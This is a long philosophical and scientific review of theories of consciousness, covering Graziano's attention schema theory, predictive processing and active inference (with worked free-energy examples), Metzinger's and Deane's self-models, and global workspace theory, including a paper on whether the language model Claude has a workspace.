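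Controlling this competition is hard because distractions keep disturbing it. Engineers often deal with such problems by giving the controller a model of what it controls, and the brain seems to do this for movement. Its body schema represents the body's shape and position. If a person leaves her left hand under a table for a few minutes, the schema becomes less accurate, and she can no longer point exactly to that hand with her right. If something pushes her hand closer to a cup and the schema doesn't update, she reaches too far and may knock the cup over. The schema omits most facts about the arm, such as where the muscles attach to the bone, because the brain can control the arm without them.

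An attention schema would do the same for attention. *Consciousness and the attention schema* (Graziano, 2020) stresses that it would represent attention itself, not describe the apple a second time. It would represent how intense and widely spread her attention is, how fast it can move, whether something seized it or she directed it, and how it is likely to affect her memory and decisions. If a distractor drew her attention and the schema did not register the change, she could not easily correct for it. The theory therefore predicts that people can attend to things they are unaware of, but control that attention poorly. Experimenters have tested this in people, and *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (2024) examines when artificial agents learn such a model and when they need it.

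Graziano (2022), in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*, argues that the human brain must have an attention schema because it controls attention well. This inference is plausible but not certain. A simple thermostat keeps a room warm without any model of how rooms heat up, though models help more when the thing being controlled is complicated and changes quickly, as attention does. The theory also needs a further claim, that the schema supplies the information behind people's reports of awareness, because even a useful control model might be inaccessible to introspection. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, separate these steps and find the later ones much less developed than the first.

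### From the model to the claim

Graziano and Webb imagine a person attending to an apple. Her brain represents the apple, herself and the relation of attention between them. Its model of this relation omits neurons, synapses and competing signals. It shows her mentally grasping the apple and then being able to act on it, but not how she does so. Unlike the apple's colour, the relation has no brightness, sharp border or exact location. Someone who knew her attention only through such a model would describe it much as people describe awareness, as a power to grasp things that sits vaguely inside her head and has no physical parts.

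The model is also automatic. The visual system represents white light as bright and almost colourless, although it is a mixture of many wavelengths, and learning the physics does not change how white looks. In the 2022 paper, Graziano treats experience as another feature the brain represents the apple as having, bound to its redness and roundness. If the person stops attending to the apple, that feature disappears and the visual features weaken. The theory therefore covers both this momentary representation and the general beliefs about minds that people build on it.

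Graziano (2024), in *Illusionism Big and Small*, sets out the route to speech in four steps. It begins with a real process, the strengthening of the apple's signals. The brain then models this process. Higher cognition draws on the model, and the person comes to believe that she is having an experience. Finally, her speech system turns the belief into words. Reports about arms and apples follow the same route, losing detail along the way:

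| Real thing | The brain's model of it | What a person can report |
|---|---|---|
| Her arm | Body schema | "My arm is raised" |
| An apple | Visual model | "There is a red apple" |
| Blood flow in her brain | None known | Nothing by introspection |
| Her attention to the apple | Attention schema | "I am aware of the apple" |

The blood flow is as real as the arm, so a process does not become reportable just by occurring in the brain.

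To identify the process at the start of the chain, Graziano looks for one that can affect neurons, resembles awareness as people describe it, and changes when their reports of awareness change. Attention and awareness both belong to someone, have a target, come in degrees, and extend to thoughts and emotions as well as sights. Memory and decision-making fit less well, since a person can be just as aware without remembering or deciding anything. Awareness need not match attention exactly, because models contain errors, but the match has to be close. Researchers still dispute whether consciousness can occur without attention, a possibility that *Conscious experience and emotion* rejects.

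The theory accounts for only part of subjectivity. In "I am aware of the apple", the attention schema supplies the basis for "am aware of", and Graziano leaves the "I" and the apple to other models. He can therefore explain why experience seems to be present, but to explain why it seems to a person to be her own, and to come from where she is sitting, he needs a self-model that the theory mostly takes for granted.

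### The Arrow B argument

Most theories of consciousness try to explain how neural activity produces a feeling, a step Graziano calls Arrow A. He criticizes them for neglecting Arrow B, the step from the feeling back to the brain. When a person says that she has an experience, neurons drive the muscles of her mouth, and other neurons drive those neurons. If she says it because of a feeling, the feeling must have changed the activity of some neurons in a pattern that carries information about it. The retina has cells that turn light into neural signals, but nobody has found cells that turn feelings into neural signals. Graziano argues that without Arrow B, she would say the same thing whether or not she had the feeling, so her report would not be evidence for it.

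This is a strong argument against the view that experience is a non-physical product of the brain. A dualist who holds this view must either find a place where physical causes don't fully explain what neurons do, or accept that experience has never caused anyone to talk about it.

A physicalist realist can reject the picture of two arrows. If an experience *is* a certain pattern of neural activity, it has all the effects of that activity. In the same way, a thermometer in a gas responds to the motion of molecules and needs no extra sensor for temperature, because temperature is a measure of that motion. *The Modeler-Schema Theory of Consciousness* (2025) similarly identifies experience with the processes and content of one physical system in the brain. Graziano anticipates this reply and insists that the neurons would have to detect "the emergent feeling itself", not the physical process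 that supposedly causes it. But this assumes that the feeling is something more than the process, which the physicalist denies.

So Arrow B does not refute physicalist realism, but physicalists still have to explain how people can report their experience. A physical process can have effects without being open to introspection, as blood flow does. Someone who identifies experience with feedback in the visual cortex, for instance, must explain how information about that feedback reaches speech. Graziano adds that even if Arrow B exists, what a person says about her experience depends on a model of it, and the brain's models are simplified. Many physicalists would agree that people misdescribe their experience, but they disagree with Graziano about whether the thing being misdescribed is a feeling.

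He also rejects the reply "I know I have a feeling because I can feel it right now" as circular. But someone who says she knows there is an apple because she can see it is not arguing in a circle, although she may be mistaken. Realists think experience gives them similar or better evidence. Showing that this evidence comes through a model would not by itself make it worthless, since vision also works through models and people learn about real apples from it.

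### Caricature and illusion

Graziano's theory depends on the brain's models usually representing something. He considers "hard illusionism", the view that the brain's model of experience represents nothing, perhaps because people learn from one another to call themselves conscious. He thinks this is unlikely because brains evolved to model things worth tracking, and people in almost all cultures seem to have a similar model of experience.

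Graziano therefore prefers to call experience, as people describe it, a caricature of attention, because a caricature simplifies and distorts a real subject for a purpose. He compares it to a police sketch. A detective should not expect the suspect to be flat and made of graphite, but should not conclude that there is no suspect either. Graziano would rather keep the word "illusion" for cases where a model goes wrong, such as a phantom limb. People don't call a person's sense of having two arms an illusion when she does have them, even if her body schema is crude.

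In *Toward a standard model of consciousness*, Graziano, Guterstam and colleagues (2019) separate "i-consciousness", the brain's selection and enhancement of information, from "m-consciousness", the mysterious inner essence that people believe they have. They argue that i-consciousness exists and that m-consciousness is the brain's rough model of it. Dennett, Frankish and the psychologist Susan Blackmore replied that this view is illusionism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) also classifies the theory as illusionist, and by 2024 Graziano was calling it "overtly illusionist".

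The critics are right that the theory is in substance a form of illusionism. Illusionists such as Frankish already accept that introspection responds to real processes in the brain. Graziano and colleagues write of a machine built to their design, "It has no qualia. It has no phenomenology", though it would claim to have experience. Calling the model a caricature emphasizes its usefulness, but if the theory is correct, what a realist wants explained still does not exist.

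### Adding a model to other theories

The four-step chain could start with something other than attention, such as the global workspace. In global workspace theory, information about an apple becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. Graziano objects that this explains how a person can say "There is an apple" but not how she can add "and I am experiencing it", because the workspace contains information only about the apple. He proposes that the brain also builds a simplified model of the workspace, and that the information in this model enters the workspace too. The person can then report both the apple and her apparent experience of it.

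According to integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that it integrates information. Graziano would amend the theory so that the brain also models how integrated its information currently is. On some readings, the original theory implies that nearly everything is slightly conscious, which the amended version avoids because objects such as rocks do not model themselves. Graziano concedes that neurons may be unable to detect integration and that he does not know what use the model would be. He also expects the theory's proponents to reject the amendment, and they have good reason to, because it would make integration something people mistake for experience rather than experience itself.

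Graziano believes that the amended theories converge. Attention strengthens signals until they reach the workspace and helps integrate an object's colour and shape, so all three models may represent the same deep processing of selected information. This agreement is less significant than it appears because he added the same kind of model to each theory.

### Other people's attention

Suppose a man is looking at a doughnut when his former girlfriend walks in. To predict whether he will reach for the doughnut, an observer has to judge whether he is attending to it, to her or to a memory. The observer must also understand that a ringing phone would pull his attention away and hold it for a moment. His gaze is only one clue, and Graziano and colleagues argue that the observer needs a model of how attention behaves. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano and Kastner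 proposed in 2011 that the same machinery computes both other people's awareness and one's own.

People can model another person's gaze as if it were a physical force. Guterstam, Graziano and colleagues showed participants a face gazing at an object and asked them to judge how the object might tip over. Their answers were biased as if the gaze were gently pushing the object, although they were unaware of treating the gaze this way. The bias disappeared when the face wore a blindfold or when participants believed it was attending to something farther away. Later experiments found that seeing a face gaze at an object also produces a weak motion signal in the viewer's visual system. Graziano suggests that representing gaze as an imaginary beam helps people keep track of who is attending to what.

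The experiments support the claim that a useful model of attention can be physically absurd, but not the claim that people apply the same model to themselves. Modeling the man's attention may lead the observer to believe that he is aware of the doughnut, but it does not make her seem to experience the doughnut from his side of the table. Graziano and colleagues point out that a person has much richer information about her own attention than about someone else's, and that she uses the model to control her own. These differences might explain why her own awareness seems more vivid, but they do not yet explain why it seems to be hers, unless the brain also ties the model to a representation of herself.

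### Does the theory leave out the feeling?

One objection is that if a person seems to have an experience, she is already having one. Graziano replies that she is never conscious of the brain's model of attention. The model's information reaches her reasoning and speech, and she believes and says what it represents. Graziano and colleagues argue that she is so certain of it because she cannot switch the model off and because a mechanism much like Lau's reality monitor marks its content as real.

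Pain is a hard case for this reply. Someone with a broken leg will say that it hurts, not just that she is convinced it does. An illusionist can answer that the hurting consists entirely of the schema, the model of the injury and their effects on her behaviour. A realist will think that this leaves out the pain itself. In 2020, Rosenthal, Gennaro, and Brown and LeDoux, among others, made the related objection that the theory explains why a machine would think and say it was conscious but not why anyone is conscious. Graziano (2018), in *The Attention Schema Theory of Consciousness*, regards the same feature as a strength, because how a machine computes information is an engineering question, not a metaphysical one.

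The theory also has trouble with its own aim of explaining what people say about experience. Thorat and Chopra report a criticism by Chalmers and the philosopher François Kammerer that an incomplete model of attention does not explain why experience seems irreducible. The body schema also omits muscle fibres and molecules, yet people do not think their arms are immaterial. Graziano and Webb can answer that the body schema represents a solid object with a shape and a place, while the attention schema represents something that has neither but still has effects. This helps explain why awareness seems intangible. But leaving out the mechanism is different from representing that there is none, and people who do not know how a telephone works rarely conclude that no mechanism could explain it.

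The schema also does not explain why red looks different from green. Graziano, who compares the schema to the spark plugs in an engine, says that it accounts only for what all experiences have in common, and that their differences come from the brain's models of colour, pain and so on.

### Is it a higher-order theory?

Several of the 2020 commentators asked whether the attention schema is just a higher-order representation. Graziano mostly agrees that it is, and he later called his theory an illusionist version of higher-order thought theory. Because the schema represents a process, it fits the strict definition of a higher-order representation that Kanai and colleagues proposed. The brain builds the schema as automatically as it builds a visual model, so the schema is not a thought, and newborns and dogs would not need the concept of seeing to have one. Graziano expects to find an attention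 schema in most mammals and birds because they can direct their attention, but Dennett suggests that dogs do not need one.

Graziano also objects that in some higher-order theories a perception "lights up" when the brain represents it, which leaves the lighting up unexplained. This objection is less fair to Rosenthal, since both men use a representation that a person is not conscious of to explain how her mental life appears to her. Rosenthal concludes that conscious experience exists and that he has explained it, whereas Graziano concludes that there is attention and a sketch of attention, with no further feeling. Experiments might show whether the representation tracks attention or perceptual states, but either result would be compatible with both conclusions.

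## Predictive processing theories and the modelled self

Graziano attributes the "I" in "I am aware of the apple" to another model, which predictive processing theorists have tried to describe. Like the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, they hold that the brain must infer what causes its sensory signals, because it has only those signals to go on. On their account, the brain does this by predicting the signals and correcting the predictions that fail. The inferred causes include the apple, the person's body and perhaps the self that seems to have the body.

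### Prediction, error and precision

The predictions come from a generative model, an internal model of how causes in the world and the body produce sensory signals. If there is an apple on the table, the model predicts a round red patch that shifts in a certain way when the viewer moves her head. The difference between the predicted signal and the actual one is the prediction error. Theorists usually arrange the model in levels. Higher levels represent slow-changing or abstract features, such as the kind of room, and send predictions down. Lower levels represent edges and colours, and send errors back up until the predictions settle. This helps explain why context affects perception. *Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) gives the example of an ambiguous shape that people see as a hairdryer in a bathroom and as a drill in a workshop.

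Some errors are only noise, so the brain also has to estimate how much to trust each signal and each prediction. This trust is measured as precision, the inverse of variance. Many theorists equate attention with adjusting precision. On this view, attending to the apple means giving more weight to the signals coming from it.

Suppose the brain predicts a heart rate of 60 beats per minute with precision 4, and the sensed rate is 70 with precision 1. The best estimate is the average of the two, weighted by precision:

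(4 × 60 + 1 × 70) / (4 + 1) = 62

A network of neurons could reach this answer without doing the division. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes how. In the simplest network it describes, the estimate keeps moving until the weighted errors cancel. They cancel at 62 because the estimate is 8 below the sensed rate, which pulls it up with a strength of 1 × 8, and 2 above the predicted rate, which pulls it down with a strength of 4 × 2. If the two precisions were swapped, the estimate would be 68, although the heart and the prediction would be the same. The same kind of weighting might explain why people can come to feel that a rubber hand is theirs.

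### Free energy, present and expected

Exact inference about a whole scene would take too much computation, so the brain would have to approximate it. Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes this approximation as minimising a quantity called variational free energy.

Let *o* stand for the sensory observations and *s* for the hidden states behind them, such as the true heart rate. The generative model assigns a probability p(o, s) to each combination of the two. The brain's current estimate is a probability distribution, q(s). Theorists call it a belief, though it need not be anything the person would say she believes. Then

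F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

where E_q means the average over q. The same quantity can take two other forms:

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s)] − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

D measures how far one distribution is from another, and is zero when they match. In the first form, F is the distance between the brain's estimate, q, and the exact answer, plus the "surprise", which is high when the model gives the observations a low probability. D is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprise. Changing q to reduce F brings the estimate closer to the exact answer. The brain cannot calculate that distance, because it does not have the exact answer. It could calculate the second form, in which F is how far the estimate is from the prior prediction (complexity) minus how well it accounts for the signal (accuracy).

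In the heart example, under the usual assumption of normally distributed noise, F equals ½[1 × (70 − s)² + 4 × (s − 60)²] plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, F is 50 if the brain keeps its prediction of 60 and 200 if it adopts the sensed value of 70. F is lowest at s = 62, where it is 40.

An organism can also reduce prediction error by acting. Deane gives the example of body temperature. The generative model predicts a healthy temperature so precisely that a hot day does not revise the prediction, and the animal moves into the shade instead. Reflexes can work this way without any foresight. Planning needs another quantity, because the observations that would result from an action have not happened yet. This is expected free energy, which scores each possible sequence of actions, or policy, π. For a single future moment, it takes this form in *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), which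 models how people read charts:

G(π) = E[−ln p\*(o)] − E[ln q(s | o, π) − ln q(s | π)]

The averages are over what the organism expects if it follows the policy. In the first term, p\* expresses preferences as probabilities, so an unwanted outcome counts as improbable and adds more to the score. The second term is how much the organism expects to learn about hidden states. Lower scores are better, and in the basic version the probability of choosing a policy is proportional to e^(−G).

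For instance, a person in a dark kitchen thinks a shape in a bowl is equally likely to be an apple or an orange. She can stay in the dark or turn on the light, so there are three possible outcomes: darkness, the sight of an apple and the sight of an orange. In the first case below, she has no preference among them, so p\* is ⅓ for each. In the second, someone is asleep in the room, so she prefers darkness, and p\* is 0.8 for darkness and 0.1 for each of the other outcomes.

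| Case | Action | Preference cost | Expected information | G | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | Stay in the dark | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 | 0.33 |
| No preference | Turn on the light | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Someone asleep | Stay in the dark | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
| Someone asleep | Turn on the light | 2.30 | 0.69 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

In the first case, curiosity is the only reason to choose the light. This is why an organism that minimises free energy need not stay in a dark room where nothing surprises it. Whyte and colleagues divide G differently, into risk, ambiguity and novelty, and the novelty term also rewards learning about the generative model itself.

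### A theory for consciousness or a theory of it

Prediction cannot be enough for experience. No term in these equations refers to experience, and they apply to many things that presumably lack it. Deane notes that researchers have used active inference to model bacteria and plants. Human brains also predict unconsciously. Whyte and colleagues cite recordings in which the sleeping brain still responded to an unexpected tone, though not to a break in a longer pattern of tones.

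*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) identifies generality as the main criticism of the free energy principle. The principle is Friston's claim that any system that persists will behave as if it were minimising free energy. The principle's proponents largely agree that it is too general to explain consciousness. Wiese and Friston (2021), in *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, write that it "is not a theory of consciousness" and treat the computations it implies as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Hohwy and Seth (2020), in *Predictive processing as a systematic basis for identifying the neural correlates of consciousness*, count this as an advantage, because a neutral framework can link brain processes to features of experience without settling what experience is. Theorists sometimes call it a theory *for* consciousness science.

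*Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness* (Friston, Wiese and Hobson, 2020) suggests getting a theory of consciousness by adding constraints on the generative model that only conscious systems would meet. This is a reasonable reply, but then the constraints explain consciousness rather than the principle. *Bayesian theories of consciousness* (Rorot, 2021) reviews such proposals and finds two recurring ingredients, the precision and complexity of the generative model. These cannot fully explain consciousness either, since a weather forecasting program can have a complex model that makes precise predictions.

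### Predicting the body in order to regulate it

The neuroscientist Anil Seth looks for the missing part of the explanation in the body. To stay alive, an organism has to keep its temperature, blood chemistry and heart rate within limits, preferably by acting before they drift. The brain therefore predicts signals from inside the body in order to control them, whereas it makes predictions about an apple to find out what the apple is like. In *Inference to the Best Prediction*, Seth traces this emphasis on control to cybernetics, the mid-century study of self-regulating systems. On his view, emotions and the basic sense of being a living body are how an organism experiences these control-oriented predictions. That would explain why fear feels bad but, unlike an apple, has no shape or surface.

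The heart example shows how the two purposes can conflict. If the brain only needed to know the heart rate, it should adopt the estimate of 62. But to bring the rate back to 60, it has to keep predicting 60 while the nervous system slows the heart. Tschantz and colleagues simulated this kind of regulation in 2022. When a simulated agent's set point was too imprecise compared with the incoming signals, the agent revised the set point instead of correcting its body.

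Smith and colleagues built simulated agents that began with no concepts of emotion and learned, over hundreds of trials, which combinations of arousal, pleasantness, behaviour and context belong together. Agents whose early training consisted mostly of one emotion, such as sadness, were later worse at recognising others. In another of their models, an agent that expected unusual bodily states misclassified panic as a heart attack. The simulations show how a predictive system could come to classify its states well or badly. But the agents received pleasantness and unpleasantness as inputs, so the simulations do not explain why any emotion feels bad.

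Seth's account is mainly about the self and the character of experience. It explains why experience would include a stable background of being alive, which *From cacophony to hierarchy* attributes to the body's constant need for regulation. It does less to explain why regulation should feel like anything, since the brain adjusts blood pressure all day without the person noticing. Seth, a realist, prefers to set the hard problem aside and explain the properties of experience one at a time. He may be right that this order is more productive, but it postpones explaining why there is any experience.

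### A self-model that does not look like a model

In predictive processing theories, the self can be one of the hypotheses in the brain's model of what causes its sensory input. A single organism with a body, a location and the ability to act would explain why certain sights, touches and heartbeats occur together, and why some events reliably follow certain intentions. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger had already argued that the self is nothing more than this model of an organism. In a passage that Deane quotes, Metzinger defines phenomenal selfhood as "The way you appear to yourself, subjectively, consciously".

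Metzinger's central idea is that the self-model is transparent, meaning that people cannot recognise it as a model because they have no introspective access to the processing that produced it. When a person imagines an apple, she can usually tell that the image is her own product. When she feels herself sitting in a chair, she has no such sense, and she takes herself to be the thing that the model represents. Her brain places this self at the centre of its model of the world and also represents it as directed at objects, such as the apple. This representation of the self as directed at objects resembles the attention schema, but it includes the one who attends.

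Metzinger's theory accounts well for ownership and the first-person point of view. It also offers an answer to the objection that an illusion of being a self would need a self to be deceived. According to Metzinger, there is only an organism whose brain represents it in a misleading way. He is an illusionist about the self but not about experience, which he thinks really occurs.

Transparency alone cannot explain experience. A person whose brain unconsciously represents a briefly flashed apple does not recognise that representation as a model, yet she does not experience the apple. Metzinger therefore adds other conditions for consciousness, including that the content be available throughout the system and appear to be happening now. Workspace theories also centre on availability, so his distinctive contribution is an account of what conscious content must include for someone to seem to have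 a self.

### Confidence in one's own control

Deane agrees that subjectivity rests on a self-model, but he describes it as a model of control. When a person moves her hand, her brain compares the predicted consequences with the actual ones. If she wears a virtual reality headset that shows her hand moving differently from how she moves it, her sense that she is moving it weakens. According to Deane, the brain makes the same kind of comparison over much longer periods. Someone who waters a plant, for example, expects water to pour out of the can at once and leaves to appear in a few weeks.

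Deane explains feelings in a similar way. A pianist learning a difficult piece may reduce her errors more slowly than she expected. She feels bad, loses confidence in what she is doing and turns to something more manageable. In the kitchen example, the equivalent is confidence in the scores for the light and the dark, and in the predictions behind them. Deane calls estimating this confidence, at every level from muscle movements to life goals, "subjective valuation", and claims that it underpins phenomenal consciousness. In his view, sensory signals mean something *for* the person because they change how well she can expect to control what matters to her survival.

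The theory fits some disturbances of experience. People with depersonalisation disorder feel detached from themselves and may describe the world as flat. Deane attributes this to a general loss of expected control, so that the world seems to offer no opportunities for action. He also argues that valuation persists when psychedelic drugs dissolve the sense of self.

Deane's theory should be judged by whether it explains experience itself, since that is its aim. Hesp and colleagues have written a program that contains a small version of his mechanism. The program compares the probabilities it assigns to its plans before and after an observation, classifies the difference as good or bad, and raises or lowers its confidence in its plans. This helped it adapt when the rules of a task were reversed, but few people would conclude that it felt disappointed. Deane could answer that the program has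 too few levels and no body to keep alive. He would then have to say how many levels are enough and why adding them turns an estimate of confidence into a feeling. For other species, he suggests looking for mechanisms that dampen the sensory effects of an animal's own movements. This might reveal which animals model their own control, but it would not show that having such a model involves feeling anything.

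### Where continuous estimates meet discrete choices

Whyte and colleagues take the more cautious approach of asking what active inference models of particular phenomena already assume about consciousness.

In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture, and the person usually sees one for a few seconds and then the other. In the model, attention makes the signals from one eye informative. Each observation from that eye has a probability of 0.7 under one state of the picture and 0.3 under the other. For the unattended eye, both probabilities are 0.5, so its observations provide no information and uncertainty about that picture grows. Eventually there is so much to learn from the unattended picture that switching attention to it has lower expected free energy than staying, and the experience changes with the switch. The model reproduces the known finding that weakening one picture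 makes people see the other for longer. It also predicts that rewarding people for one picture will make it dominate, and that lowering that picture's contrast can cancel this advantage.

Whyte and colleagues draw three commitments from such models. First, perception and action minimise variational and expected free energy. Second, the contents of consciousness correspond to q(s), the brain's estimates of hidden states, so experience cannot change unless an estimate changes. Third, content becomes conscious where continuous sensory estimates meet discrete choices of action. The lower levels estimate quantities that vary smoothly, such as contrast and motion, but someone deciding whether to say "apple" or "orange" is choosing between distinct alternatives. To be conscious, an estimate must change slowly enough to persist while sensory signals fluctuate, and be precise enough to separate the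 alternatives. It must be able to inform a choice, but the person need not act on it.

They also sketch an application to sleep. In deep sleep, low levels of the neurotransmitter acetylcholine might make the messages between levels too imprecise to reach the slower level, which would explain why people report fewer dreams. In REM sleep the messages reach it, but the model's predictions about what follows what are loose. This would account for the strangeness of dreams.

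The third commitment may solve a puzzle that the philosopher Andy Clark discusses in *Beyond the 'Bayesian blur'*. A person sees an apple, rather than something 70 percent apple and 30 percent orange, even if her brain deals in probabilities. If access requires the brain to settle temporarily on one alternative, experience should look definite even when the processing behind it is probabilistic.

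But this is a theory of access. An estimate that could inform a choice is very close to what Block meant by access-conscious content, because Whyte and colleagues found their criterion by looking for the estimates that drive reports. They consider the criterion necessary and sufficient in humans and in animals with similar brains, and take no position on very different systems. Researchers built these models to reproduce reports, so the models provide no argument against the view that people also experience shades of colour they cannot report. Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, also places access at a translation from continuous sensory states to discrete symbols, with continuous prediction remaining unconscious until it is translated. He is more explicit that his theory leaves phenomenal experience aside. His version predicts an observable change in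 the brain, in which graded similarities between patterns of neural activity collapse into categories.

Another worry is that modellers can fit nearly any result by changing the generative model. Whyte and colleagues reply that the models share their basic quantities. Almost all of them treat attention as a change in sensory precision, for example, so an effect of attention that nobody could model this way would count against most of them at once. The theory also implies that a stimulus should enter awareness sooner if the person has selected it for attention or an eye movement, which researchers are testing with motion-induced blindness. If these predictions failed, the result would count mostly against the theory's assumptions about attention and hardly at all against its claim about continuous and discrete estimates. Whyte and colleagues acknowledge that the predictions do not follow directly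 from the theory's core. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* describes a weaker reading of this kind of work, in which active inference only constrains other theories by requiring that whatever a system experiences be among its estimates.

Neurorepresentationalism, proposed by the neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz, gives action a smaller role. In this theory, conscious experience is the brain's best guess about the body and its surroundings. This guess combines all the senses in a single overview, which allows an animal to pursue goals and not just react. The overview is useful for action, but what a person sees can change without the person selecting an action or shifting attention. The theory gives a reason why experience is rich and includes several senses at once. Like the account of Whyte and colleagues, it explains more about what a conscious representation contains than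 about why having one feels like something.

### A world model that contains itself

Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria (2025), in *A beautiful loop*, do aim to explain experience as such. They propose three conditions.

The first condition is a world model, which sets the limits of what the system can know or act on. It covers the person's surroundings and body, as well as her memories and sense of self. The second is that interpretations compete to enter this model. If there is a noise in the kitchen, the brain may consider a cat, a burglar and a falling apple as causes. An interpretation wins if it reduces uncertainty in the long run and fits with the rest of the model, so the cat has an advantage if the person owns one. The third condition, which Laukkonen and colleagues call epistemic depth, is that the system keeps sharing the resulting beliefs throughout its levels. The world model then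 becomes an input to the process that produces it, much as a speaker hears her own voice. They argue that this is how the model comes to contain the knowledge that it exists.

To express this mathematically, they add a "hyper-model" that represents and controls precision at every level. In the heart example, ordinary inference produces the estimate of 62. The hyper-model would represent the 4 and the 1, along with the corresponding weights for vision, memory and everything else. This knowledge belongs to the world model as a whole and not to a self within it, so the theory allows for experience without any sense of self, as some meditators report. Laukkonen says in the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail* that he and Chandaria drew on their own meditation practice for the theory.

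The third condition matters most for distinguishing conscious from unconscious processes, because unconscious processes can also compete to explain a signal. Laukkonen thinks all three conditions are falsifiable but admits that the loop is the hardest to test. As evidence for the loop, he cites the breakdown of communication between brain regions under anaesthesia and in meditators who can induce a lapse of consciousness. But workspace theorists expect the same breakdown, so this evidence does not favour a loop over a broadcast.

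It is also unclear what would count as having the loop. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) points out that the theory describes systems in terms of beliefs, but someone has to choose which physical variables to interpret as beliefs. Proponents must show that the description captures facts about the system and not just the modeller's choice. *Awareness of being*, which models mindfulness and mind-wandering, suggests that a form of attention to the system's own modes of thinking could be a mechanism for epistemic depth, but calls the connection speculative.

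Even if the mechanism were clear, the word "knowledge" would still need justification, because a signal can feed back into a system without the system knowing anything, as when sound from a loudspeaker re-enters the microphone. The hyper-model does more than feed a signal back, because it represents how the brain weighs its own signals. It would therefore count as a higher-order representation even on Kanai and colleagues' strict definition, but that leaves open why such a representation should make anything felt. Laukkonen and colleagues make the representation global and continuous, which may explain why experience seems unified, but they have not shown why the same processing could not happen without experience.

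### Why a predictive system would find itself puzzling

Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019), in *Bayesing qualia*, address the meta-problem instead. The brain makes intermediate inferences from raw sensory signals, such as that something looks round and red, before it judges that there is an apple on the table. Clark and colleagues argue that the brain represents some of these inferences as especially certain. A person may wonder whether the apple is really red, since a pale apple under a red lamp could look the same, but she will hardly doubt that it *looks* red.

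A sufficiently advanced agent can notice that these states, though certain, leave open how things are in the world, and it will therefore distinguish its experience from the world. According to Clark and colleagues, it will then represent the experience as irreducibly special and become more and more puzzled by it. Graziano explains why awareness seems intangible, and this account complements his by explaining why people are so sure of how things look to them.

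However, this explanation has a gap. The red lamp example shows that an experience does not establish what is on the table, but the hard problem is about whether the brain determines what the experience is like. Someone could be certain that the apple looks red, unsure whether it is red, and content to believe that its looking red is a state of her visual system. To explain why so many people resist that last belief, Clark and colleagues must add that introspection reveals none of the inferences that make the apple look red. This addition makes their account considerably more convincing and closer to Graziano's.

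They do not consider themselves illusionists. In a passage from the paper quoted on The Philosophy Forum, a discussion site, they call their story "realist in that it identifies qualia with distinctive mid-level sensory states". An illusionist could accept that these states exist but deny that they should be called "qualia". Chalmers could also accept them and still ask why they come with any experience.

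## What workspace, recurrent, integrated information and brainstem theories say about subjectivity

Higher-order, attention schema and many predictive theories explain subjectivity by something the brain represents about itself. Their main rivals explain it in other ways: workspace theories by how widely information travels, recurrent theories by feedback between sensory areas, integrated information theory by a system's causal power over itself, and brainstem theories by the regulation of the body. Most of these rivals give a self-model no essential role, so they have to explain in another way why an experience belongs to someone.

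### The global workspace

Baars pictured the brain as a collection of specialised processors, each fast, automatic and largely cut off from the rest. One recognises faces, another parses sentences, another keeps the body upright, and none of them needs consciousness. The workspace connects them by selecting one piece of information at a time and making it available to them all, so that a person who sees an apple can name it, remember it or decide not to eat it.

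*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes the neural version of the theory, in which the workspace is a network of neurons with long axons, spread through the brain but densest in prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. A faint picture of an apple starts a wave of activity in visual areas, which soon dies out there if it is too weak. If the wave is strong enough, the activity suddenly becomes self-sustaining about 250 milliseconds after the picture appears, spreads, and strengthens the visual activity that started it. Theorists call this ignition. A picture shown exactly at threshold ignites the workspace on some trials and not on others, and intermediate levels of activity are rare. Because the workspace holds one thing at a time, even a strong stimulus can fail to enter while something else occupies it, which is how the theory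 explains why people busy with a task can miss a person in a gorilla suit.

Dehaene complains, in his part of the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, that people often mistake workspace theory for a theory about prefrontal cortex alone. But he does expect prefrontal neurons to represent everything a person is conscious of, in full detail. If an illusion makes two equal lines look unequal, for example, activity there should represent them as unequal.

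In workspace theory, a woman's sight of an apple is hers in the sense that her speech, memory and planning can all use the broadcast information, which doesn't have to refer to her. Dehaene and Naccache add a second property, self-monitoring, through which a system gathers information about its own errors and knowledge. They link it to higher-order thought and the attention schema. Researchers at Anthropic found something like a workspace inside Claude, a language model. Dehaene and Naccache take the results to show that this workspace existed before the later training that gave the model an assistant's perspective, and that at that stage it seemed to lack self-monitoring. So information might be globally available in a system with hardly any sense of itself.

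### Is availability the same as experience?

In Block's terms, all of this explains access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache come close to conceding this when they write of being conscious "in the functional sense we call access consciousness". But they also hold that the entry of information into the workspace is what people call being conscious of it, "nothing more, nothing less". In the debate that Mudrik and colleagues record, Dehaene said that the theory covers what a person experiences at a given moment, and that reports are only a way to find this out.

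The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks that memory experiments count against workspace theory. Participants see an array of objects and then a second array in which one object has changed, and they usually miss the change. But if a cue shown between the two arrays points to where the change will occur, they can tell which object was replaced. Lamme concludes that they experienced the whole first array and lost most of it when the second one overwrote it. Workspace theorists can also explain this result by saying that the details were held unconsciously in a buffer until the cue brought one of them into the workspace. Some independent evidence supports this explanation, since a cue that arrives hundreds of milliseconds after a faint stimulus can make people see it when they would otherwise have missed it.

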